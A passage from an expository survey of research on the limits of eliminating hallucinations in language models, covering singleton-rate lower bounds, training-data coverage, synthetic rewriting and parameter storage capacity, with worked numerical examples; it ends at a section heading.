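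Imperfect examples raise the data requirement further. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies learning from example answers that may not be the best possible. In the worst case, the number of examples a learner needs to perform within *ε* of the people who wrote them grows as 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*. For an *ε* of 1%, 1/*ε*² is 10,000 and 1/*ε* is 100. The requirement returns to 1/*ε* if the system may give two or more answers and only the best one counts. This could help with code, where tests can identify a working program, but a user given one true and one false answer still has to tell them apart.

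### True examples may not show what is false

Even with perfect training data, a developer may be unable to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) study models that produce statements without being asked questions. A developer must choose one model from a fixed set of candidates using only true examples. Wu and colleagues prove that this can fail with only two candidates, even when one of them almost never hallucinates.

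In a simple case, one candidate model writes only about history, the other writes only about geography, and the training data is about chemistry, so it gives no hint as to which model is reliable. The proof also covers training data about both history and geography. Suppose that every possible statement about one topic is true, only a tiny fraction of the statements about the other are true, and half of the examples come from each topic. If that fraction contains far more than two million true statements, a sample of 1,000 examples will probably contain no repeats, and it will look the same whichever topic has only true statements. For any number of examples, a large enough set of true statements has this effect. Any method of choosing between the models can then have a probability of more than one third of picking the one that always hallucinates.

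Karpowicz lists this result directly after the negligibility theorem. The two results concern different tasks, which is why they only seem to conflict. The Rote Memorizer does not have to come from a fixed set of candidates, and it can leave an unseen question blank. Wu and colleagues agree that a program that only repeats its true training data never hallucinates, but object that it cannot produce anything new.

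To produce new statements safely, a learner needs some prior knowledge of which sets of facts are possible. Wu and colleagues measure how much these sets vary using the VC dimension, the largest number of statements that could be true or false in every combination. A thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts have a VC dimension of 1,000, and a rule linking them lowers it. If the dimension is *d*, a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*/*ε* is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, and for some collections of possible facts no method can do much better. The learner must also be free to build a model outside any fixed set of candidates. It finds every set of facts that fits the examples, then looks for the most informative model that rarely produces statements outside any of those sets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not computationally efficient.

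### Asking which outputs are wrong

A developer can add information by asking whether particular outputs are valid. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, assume access to an "oracle" that answers such questions, which could be a person or, for a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX, the program that compiles it. They imagine a model trained on poems by four-year-olds and papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. The model may learn to write what look like mathematical papers but contain no valid proofs, and without negative feedback this error may go undetected.

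Their method works as follows:

1. From a family of models, choose the one that best fits the true examples and cannot produce any output on a list of known errors. The list is empty at first.
2. Generate outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each one.
3. If all of them are valid, stop. Otherwise, add the errors to the list and return to step 1.
4. If this goes on for too many rounds, pick one of the models at random. Keep only those of its outputs that at least one later model could also produce, and replace the others with a statement known to be valid.

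Step 4 may create a model outside the original family. A method that stays within the family may need to ask the oracle exponentially many questions. Suppose each model outputs 0 half the time and its own number the other half, and only one model's own number is valid. To find that model, the method has to ask about the numbers one by one. A program that always outputs 0 is outside the family, but it is never wrong and requires no search.

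Kalai and colleagues describe the amount of data this method needs as reasonable, but it is reasonable only in comparison with requirements that grow exponentially. With a tolerance of *ε* both for errors and for lost coverage, the number of true examples grows as 1/*ε*² and the number of questions to the oracle as 1/*ε*³. Both are also proportional to the logarithm of the number of models in the family. For networks with a billion 32-bit parameters and a tolerance of 2%, the method would need roughly 80 trillion examples and 4 quadrillion questions, ignoring constant factors.

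Computation is a separate obstacle. Step 1 requires finding the best model that avoids every known error, and Hanneke and colleagues count this as a single operation. The method is fast if step 1 can be done quickly, but they do not show how to do that for neural networks. They also study a version that tolerates a fixed share of invalid outputs, and their algorithm for it may be slow even if step 1 takes no time.

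### When users ask something new

The negligibility theorem assumes that users' questions resemble the training questions. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) accepts the theorem's conclusion under this condition but argues that the condition doesn't hold in the real world. Xu's reasons are that the future may differ from the past and that nobody can list in advance every task a system will face. Xu cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and concludes that it always will be, but is eventually slaughtered.

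Bowen Xu distinguishes errors about facts in the training data, which developers can correct, from wrong generalizations to new cases, which he considers inevitable. He does not think a system should avoid these errors by declining to answer every new question, since one that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. He also argues that a separate program for detecting errors would have the same problem, because it would have to generalize to new cases.

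This objection weakens the guarantee. If 5% of users' questions come from outside the training distribution, the limit on the memorizer's error rate rises from 2% to 6.9%, since it may fail on all of those questions. But Bowen Xu doesn't show how often a model that generalizes would be wrong on such questions, or how many errors it could avoid by abstaining only on the doubtful ones.

### Data and algorithms instead of computability

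Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any practical problem with hallucinations comes from the data or the algorithm, including its running time, and not from the diagonal argument. For the questions people actually ask, this follows from their theorem. They also say their conclusion holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare the necessary data, so the theorem does not show whether eliminating hallucinations is feasible.

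By contrast, Mohsin and colleagues count the need for impractically many examples as an intrinsic limit. If a model must learn arbitrary answers to every short string, the two views differ largely in wording, because the 10^35 examples required are finite but unobtainable. The disagreement is substantive for real questions, where a model could need billions or trillions of examples, depending on how many separate facts users ask about and how much of the rest it can work out from rules.

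## The view that training data is the barrier

A model that learns by imitating text will often be wrong about facts that the text mentions once or not at all. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this idea into a lower bound on the error rate, which holds even if every statement in the training data is true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

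*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, concludes from Kalai and Vempala's results that the hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from the data. Unlike the diagonal argument, their bound therefore links the error rate to something that more data could change.

### Recognizing true statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with a simpler task than writing, in which a classifier judges whether a plausible statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid and drawn from real text, and the other half are false and drawn at random. Any language model can act as the classifier by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements, and rejecting the rest.

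A model that often fails this test must also often write falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text and the share of its own output that the model would accept. The proof has four steps.

1. The classifier can accept a false statement or reject a valid one. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so twice the misclassification rate equals the share of false statements accepted plus the share of valid text rejected.
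2. Every accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If the classifier accepts 10% of the false statements, the model therefore writes one of them at least 10% of the time.
3. If the classifier rejects 10% of valid text, a model with *δ* = 0 also writes statements that the classifier would reject 10% of the time. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest are false.
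4. Adding steps 2 and 3, and allowing for *δ*, gives the inequality.

For birthdays, the term |*V*|/|*E*| is only about 0.5%, even if "I don't know" also counts as valid, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.

The inequality doesn't show why a model fails the test, and missing data is only one possible reason. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and attribute the error to the weaker model. The data argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no learnable rule.

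### Facts that appear once

A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If the data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

Singletons provide an estimate of how much the data has missed. Suppose someone removes one of the 100 million statements at random. There is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, in which case the remaining data doesn't include that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and Alan Turing devised this way of estimating it.

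A base model (one that has only been pretrained) learns to state birthdays about as often as its training text does, even for people it has no information about. For those people, it can do little better than guess a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. So if the singleton rate is 20%, its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. Most of these errors concern people missing from the data. The model may also be wrong about the singletons, but the bound doesn't depend on that.

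The exact theorem subtracts three terms from the singleton rate. With *N* training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The third term allows for chance in the sample. The table shows its effect for a singleton rate of 20% and *δ* = 0.

| Birthday statements in the data | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on error rate |
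|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The "at least 20%" in the birthday example is therefore an approximation for large amounts of data. It is also close to the best possible bound, because Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% when there are 100 million statements.

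Like the negligibility theorem, this one assumes that users' questions resemble the training text. Einstein's birthday, for example, appears many times in that text, and large models seldom get it wrong, so users who mostly ask about celebrities will see fewer errors than the bound suggests.

Kalai and Vempala apply the same reasoning to other kinds of facts. Their extreme case is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts report something mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to books and articles appear in more than one place, because authors, universities and indexes all list them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The singleton bound therefore does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known and most damaging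 hallucinations. In one case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references.

### Why more of the same text helps slowly

Adding more text repeats some facts that had appeared only once (singletons), but it also brings in new singletons. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a constant fraction of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection becomes. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which keeps singletons from becoming repeated facts.

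The singleton rate can still fall, because it is a share of all examples, not of distinct facts. If the number of distinct facts grows as the 0.8 power of the amount of text, and a constant share of them are singletons, the singleton rate falls as the −0.2 power. Ten times as much text would reduce it from 20% to 12.6%, and reducing it to 2% would take 100,000 times as much. The 0.8 exponent is hypothetical, but any exponent close to 1 would make progress similarly slow.

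Mohsin and colleagues give a different estimate for arbitrary facts. For *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts, an error rate of *ε* and a probability of failure of *δ′*, they put the minimum number of examples at roughly (*m*/*ε*²) × ln(*m*/*δ′*). For a million facts, with both *ε* and *δ′* at 1%, this is about 180 billion, ignoring constant factors. That is too high if the examples are correct and cover the facts evenly, because a lookup table would then need only *m* × ln(*m*/*δ′*) examples, or about 18 million, to have a 99% chance of containing every fact. But real text covers facts very unevenly, and a fact that makes up one in a trillion statements will take about a trillion statements to appear once.

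### Why the bound does not cover a model that abstains

The lower bound on hallucination depends on calibration as well as training data. Suppose a model correctly reproduces every birthday in its training data and states no others. Real text would mention an unfamiliar person's birthday 20% of the time, but this model never does, so its miscalibration, *δ*, is about 20%. Subtracting this from the singleton rate leaves a lower bound of zero. A model that replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person avoids the bound in the same way, with no additional training data.

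Pretraining pushes a model away from this behaviour, because a model that gives no probability to unfamiliar birthdays predicts badly when one appears. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* equals the rate at which the loss changes as the probabilities of all accepted statements rise or fall by the same factor. If *δ* is not zero, scaling them in one direction would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a *δ* close to zero.

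Post-training has different objectives from pretraining, so it can make a model less well calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. Kalai and Vempala regard this as consistent with their theory, though they note that it concerns a different kind of calibration.

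"Calibration" in this theorem compares how often a model writes statements of a given probability with how often they occur in text. An abstaining model is not calibrated in this sense, but its confidence may still be accurate in the ordinary sense. It could be right on 90% of the questions where it reports 90% confidence, and abstain on the rest. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that has both few errors and accurate confidence.

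### Tests with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. This share was about half the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too.

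They then fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the data contained fewer singletons. Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination without changing the original singleton rate, by repeating some examples to make the model overconfident about them. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end increased hallucination, but repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

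The 40% reduction applies to biographies that the model wrote freely. When Miao and Kearns asked for a particular person's details, accuracy stayed about the same with repetition but kept improving slowly with ordinary training. Repetition therefore seems to have made the model write more often about people whose details it had already learned, without teaching it more about others, so it is of little use to someone who asks about those others.

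Removing singletons may also have a drawback. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but in science some guesses are much more likely to be true than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) drops this assumption for a "frontier" of promising candidates. A model that proposes these candidates should produce one hallucination per discovery if each has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if each has a 10% chance.

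In one study, models were trained to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers dated from after the models' original training. Models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries, and the diversity of the data did not explain the difference. This is a reason to keep singletons in the training data of a system that generates hypotheses, because experiments can reject the false ones, but it is a weaker reason to keep them for a system that answers questions about birthdays.

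### How accuracy rises with the number of documents

The singleton bound does not show how many mentions are enough for a model to learn a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied this in real training data. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

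BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts overstate the number of useful documents. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so 10,000 documents may include about 3,300 useful ones.

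Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. First, people who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Second, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

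Kandpal and colleagues expected little benefit from collecting more web text. Increasing the data about fivefold usually brought small gains, and different collections covered the same facts. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the questions' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to be competitive on the rarest facts.

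These models were from 2022 or earlier, but later work has found the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a model with public training data, through six stages of training. In every language studied, the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared often in that data, and it learned many of them early. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys similar results in medicine, law and less widely used languages. In one study it cites, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the symptoms.

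Badhe and colleagues attribute part of this to how training works. A common fact repeatedly pushes the parameters in the same direction. A rare fact does so only occasionally, and later training on other text can undo the change. The model can also reduce its loss by learning what is typical. For an unknown person born in eighteenth-century France, it may learn to predict "peasant", which is a reasonable guess across the whole population but wrong for many individuals.

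### Three exposures or a thousand

Estimates of how often a model must encounter a fact differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because they measure different things. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) tested whether trained models could reproduce sentences after further training on them. None came close to perfect recall after one exposure, but most reproduced ordinary sentences almost perfectly after three.

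In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each exposure to a fact could word it differently. The models needed about 1,000 exposures per fact to reach full storage capacity, and with 100 exposures they stored about half as much. A model with spare capacity can learn many facts from fewer than 1,000 exposures.

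Reproducing a sentence is also easier than knowing a fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish a model that remembers the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from one that can use the information in any wording. They tested only the second ability, by asking models to complete sentences about invented people in wordings that they had not seen for those people. Learning took place in three phases:

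1. The models learned which answers were common, such as which universities appeared most often.
2. Their performance stopped improving while they developed the internal connections needed to look up a person by name.
3. They began to learn facts about individuals.

The length of the second phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. One explanation Zucchet and colleagues offer is that a model must be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the details belong to that person. Including some people's biographies more often than others' shortened this phase but slowed the learning of facts about the people who appeared less often. Training first on a small group and then on everyone gave better results than using either an even or an uneven mixture throughout.

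Hallucination began in the third phase. As soon as the models learned facts about people in their training data, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Their predictions for these unseen people were more concentrated than they would have been if the models had learned only which answers were common. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones. This difference is useful for abstention, because it means a trained model retains some information about what it hasn't learned.

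The rest of the training data also affects how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of "junk" from which the model could learn no lasting facts. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a marker at the start of each useful text, similar to the site name on a web page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Developers can therefore gain a good deal from labelling or filtering their existing text.

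*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes plotting the chance of correct recall against the number of times a model has encountered a fact, rather than looking for a single threshold. This fits the evidence better, since the number of encounters needed depends on the model, the wording, the competing text and the accuracy required.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that if the growth of training data continued, developers would train on datasets as large as this stock between 2026 and 2032.

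The stock of public text would be large enough to cover a great many facts if people wrote about them evenly. If a sentence stating a birthday takes 15 tokens, the birthdays of eight billion people at 1,000 exposures each would fill 120 trillion tokens, or 40% of the stock. At 100 exposures they would fill 4%, and at three exposures about 0.1%. But most people's birthdays never appear in public text, while Einstein's appears many times.

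The stock also limits how far developers can reduce the singleton rate by collecting more data. A developer who already uses 15 trillion tokens could increase that amount at most 20-fold. With the hypothetical exponent used above, a 20-fold increase would reduce the singleton rate from 20% to 11%.

Training data contains errors. Mohsin and colleagues put the share of noise at 2–3%, without defining what counts as an error. If 2.5% of statements were wrong independently of one another, a model that relied on a single mention of each fact would get one fact in 40 wrong. With three mentions of each, a majority would be wrong for only about one fact in 540. Random errors therefore do the most harm to rarely mentioned facts, which are already the hardest to learn. Repetition does not protect against misconceptions, because people copy them. Kalai and colleagues observe that base models may repeat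 such mistakes, though post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Other statements have become outdated. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that more than half of the information may be out of date after six months, but this can apply only to facts that change quickly, such as prices or office-holders, and not to fixed ones such as birthdays. A model cannot learn who won an election held after its training ended, however much older text it is trained on.

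Fine-tuning a model on new facts can damage what it already knows. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on facts about new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. These models had only 44 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

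Badhe and colleagues also describe knowledge that was never fully written down or digitized. Doctors, lawyers and craftspeople know procedures that few documents explain in full. Some regions digitized their historical records late or incompletely, so records that exist on paper are missing from web text. Digitization could supply these records, but somebody would first have to write down the procedures, and most everyday events, such as lunches, leave no record at all.

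### Whether rewriting can replace new text

If a model needs many exposures to a fact, developers can create them by having another model rewrite the few documents that mention it. Allen-Zhu and Li did this on a small scale by having a language model write 40 versions of each of up to a million biographies, so a thousand exposures to a fact took only 25 passes through the data. Zucchet and colleagues found that varied wording, and especially a varied order of facts, was important for learning facts in a usable form, which suggests that rewriting documents is better than copying them.

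Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested a more ambitious version in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. In their method, a model first proposes ways of studying a document, such as writing questions about it or relating its facts to one another, then applies them to generate training text. They used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the source documents for a set of SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia. The trained model answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the figures were 26% and about 10%.

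This is strong evidence that a shortage of exposures is partly a problem of method. The facts were already in the documents, and the model learned four times as many of them without any new human text. However, Lin and colleagues knew which documents contained the answers. A developer of a general assistant cannot predict which obscure facts people will ask about, so it would have to rewrite nearly every document.

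They also tried the method on all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better on factual questions than some models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words, or roughly 6 billion tokens, so the method generated about 170 tokens for each original one. At the same ratio, rewriting the whole stock of public text would produce about 50 quadrillion tokens. A developer would leave out much of that stock because it is repetitive or useless, but would need some way to recognize which rare documents are worth rewriting.

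Rewriting also cannot supply facts that the data lacks, and the singleton rate can conceal this limit. Suppose a developer takes the 20 million birthdays that appear once and has a model restate each one 1,000 times. A model trained on the result may reproduce those birthdays much more reliably, and the singleton rate falls from 20% to zero. But the next birthday statement from the original source still has a 20% chance of being about someone absent from the data, because the restatements include no new people. The singleton rate no longer measures what is missing, since the examples are no longer independent draws from the source.

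A rewriting model can add facts that follow from those in the documents, such as a person's age at death from their dates of birth and death. It can only guess at an arbitrary fact that the documents neither state nor imply, and a second model trained on the guess would learn the first one's hallucination. Rewriting also multiplies mistakes in the original documents, so a false birthday that appeared once would appear a thousand times in different words.

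## The view that model size is the barrier

A model can get a fact wrong even if its training text states that fact many times. What it learns has to fit into a fixed number of parameters, and if there are too few, it stores some facts only approximately. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) derive a lower bound on the error rate that separates this cause from missing data.

### Missing coverage and lossy storage

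They imagine *N* questions, each with *K* possible answers. The correct answers are random, so none of them gives a clue to any other. The model sees the answers to *M* questions in training and stores what it has learned in a memory of *B* bits. It must then answer a question drawn at random from all *N*, without abstaining or looking anything up. The bound is:

error rate ≥ (*M*/*N*) × *D* + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

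Here *D* is the smallest share of the *M* answers that any method of storage could get wrong. The derivation has four steps.

1. The model has never seen the question with probability 1 − *M*/*N*. Nothing in its memory bears on the answer, so it can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*K*. This gives the second term, for missing coverage.
2. The model has seen the question with probability *M*/*N*. Its memory has *B*/*M* bits for each answer it saw.
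3. Picking out one of *K* equally likely answers takes log2(*K*) bits. If *B*/*M* is at least that large, the model can recall everything it saw, and *D* is zero.
4. If *B*/*M* is smaller, some answers must come out wrong. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives *D* as the solution of *B*/*M* = log2(*K*) − *h*(*D*) − *D* × log2(*K* − 1), where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log2(*D*) − (1 − *D*) log2(1 − *D*). The two subtracted terms are the bits saved by not recording which answers are wrong and what they should have been.

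### Ten possible answers and 160 bits

A fact with ten possible answers takes log2(10), or about 3.32, bits to store, so a 160-bit memory can hold 48 facts without error. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect of spreading those 160 bits evenly over 5,000 questions.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error rate on facts seen | Error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
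| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

With more data, the model stores each fact less accurately, but its overall error rate still falls. A model could instead store 48 facts exactly and ignore the rest. If it had to guess on the other questions, its error rate would be 89.1%, higher than the 83.1% in the last row. If it could abstain on them, it would give 48 right answers and no false ones, while the model in the last row could not answer any question with confidence. The best use of a small memory therefore depends on whether the model may abstain.

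The calculation favours the model in one respect, because it assumes that the model can identify the questions it has seen without using any memory. Recording which 48 of the 5,000 questions the memory covers would take another 387 bits, more than twice the size of the 160-bit memory. If this record had to fit within the 160 bits, the memory could hold only 12 facts. A model that abstains needs some such record to identify the questions it can't answer.

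### Overloading an adapter

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They invented names, assigned each one a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained existing models on these pairs. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters whose size depends on a setting called its rank. Guessing would give an error rate of 90%. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, the error rates on facts it had seen were:

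| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

At rank 16, three other models also did much worse as the number of facts grew. With 8,192 facts, the error rate was 29.1% for Qwen3-32B, 33.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and 43.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With 28,672 facts, all three were close to guessing.

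With 512 facts, the DeepSeek model was wrong on 3.5% of questions worded as in training, but on 15.2% of paraphrases. On names it had never seen, its error rate stayed near 90%, as the second term of the bound predicts.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real knowledge is not random, that adapter rank is only a stand-in for *B*, and that their experiments with invented facts leave out some causes of hallucination, including outdated knowledge, conflicting evidence and poor calibration.

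### How many bits a parameter can hold

Applying the bound to a whole model requires knowing how much its parameters can store. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with their invented biographies, each containing about 47.6 bits of information on birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The ratio hardly changed with the model's depth or width. After only 100 exposures, it was about 1 bit per parameter.

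These figures cast doubt on whether the adapters in the previous experiment were full. By the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million parameters, enough to store some 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The digits for 8,192 names take only about 27,000 bits, yet the error rate was 70.4%. An adapter may store facts less efficiently than a model trained from scratch, but this one's estimated capacity was more than 200 times what the digits required, which suggests that training was also a limit. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, in two wordings on each of ten passes. Larger adapters may have done better partly because they learned faster.

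Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues obtained a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained models helped to compress those strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They counted any information about the exact strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted information in facts that the model had read in many wordings, so the two figures need not agree.

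*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a more recent, lower measurement of 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for very small models trained on random labels. The paper presents this as the amount the models stored, not as an upper limit.

Quantization, a common way of making models cheaper to run, stores each parameter in fewer bits after training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8-bit parameters held as much knowledge as 16-bit ones, but 4-bit parameters held only 0.7 bits of knowledge each. They suggest that developers who want good 4-bit models may have to allow for quantization during training.

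The other is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model has many groups of parameters and uses only a few for each token. A model with 32 such groups used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern in released mixture-of-experts models, where the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall and the number in use at a time explained 41%. Developers can therefore add room for facts without a matching increase in computation per token.

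### Training models on Wikidata

Wikidata is a public database that records facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a museum, "architect" and the architect's name. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained four existing models on 46 million triples whose subjects had a Wikipedia page. The largest model, LLaMA-2-13b, scored 81.6% on a measure that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, scored 63.1%. All four models recalled popular facts better than obscure ones.

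A lack of capacity cannot explain LLaMA-2-13b's errors. Even at 30 bits each, 46 million triples take up 1.4 billion bits, about 5% of what 13 billion parameters can hold at 2 bits each. But training was short, with at most 20 passes. Each pass covered only 30% of the triples, chosen to favour those the model found hardest, so the average triple appeared at most six times.

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much smaller models for much longer. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could recall at least 95%. For a table of company records, capacity grew in proportion to model size and also rose with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, the models could hardly memorize facts accurately.

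Capacity also grew in proportion to model size on Wikidata. Lu and colleagues extended the fitted line and estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize the whole database, which they put at 15 billion triples. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had about 300 million parameters. Both parameter counts leave out the parameters that represent individual tokens.

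### What a trillion parameters could hold

The capacity measurements allow a separate estimate. Suppose that a fact takes 30 bits. This is generous for a founding year, which Li puts at about 9 bits, but reasonable for a fact whose answer could be any of Wikidata's more than 100 million entries, since picking out one of those takes about 27 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could then hold:

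(10^12 × 2) / 30 ≈ 67 billion facts

That is more than four times the 15 billion triples in Wikidata. Wikidata probably contains well under 15 billion separate statements, because its export format often uses several triples for one statement. The table shows the estimate for other measured capacities.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Facts held | Share of capacity that 15 billion triples would use |
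|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 67 billion | 23% |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts | 1.5 | 51 billion | 29% |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 33 billion | 45% |
| 1,000 exposures, then 4-bit storage | 0.7 | 23 billion | 64% |
| 100 exposures, 32 experts | 0.67 | 22 billion | 68% |

The third row implies that 450 billion parameters would be enough for Wikidata after 100 exposures, a little under half of what Lu and colleagues estimated.

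All of these figures are optimistic because they leave out three things. The first is the space needed to identify the subject of a fact. This was small in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where 20 million people had names drawn from 160 million possible ones, so recording which names were in use took only about 3 bits per person. Real names are less predictable. If identifying a subject took 30 bits, a subject with ten facts would need 3 extra bits per fact, but a subject with a single fact would need twice as much space in total.

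A model also has to store skills such as grammar, arithmetic and programming in the same parameters as its facts, and nobody has established how much of a large model's capacity the skills take up. Morris and colleagues observed this competition for space in models trained on real text. Once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual passages and more about general patterns.

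The third omission is that real text mentions many facts far fewer than 100 times. If a model stored 1 bit per parameter, used half its parameters for skills and needed 60 bits per fact, a trillion parameters would hold about 8 billion facts, roughly half of Wikidata's triples. So less favourable assumptions could eliminate the margin in the first estimate.

### What structure among facts saves

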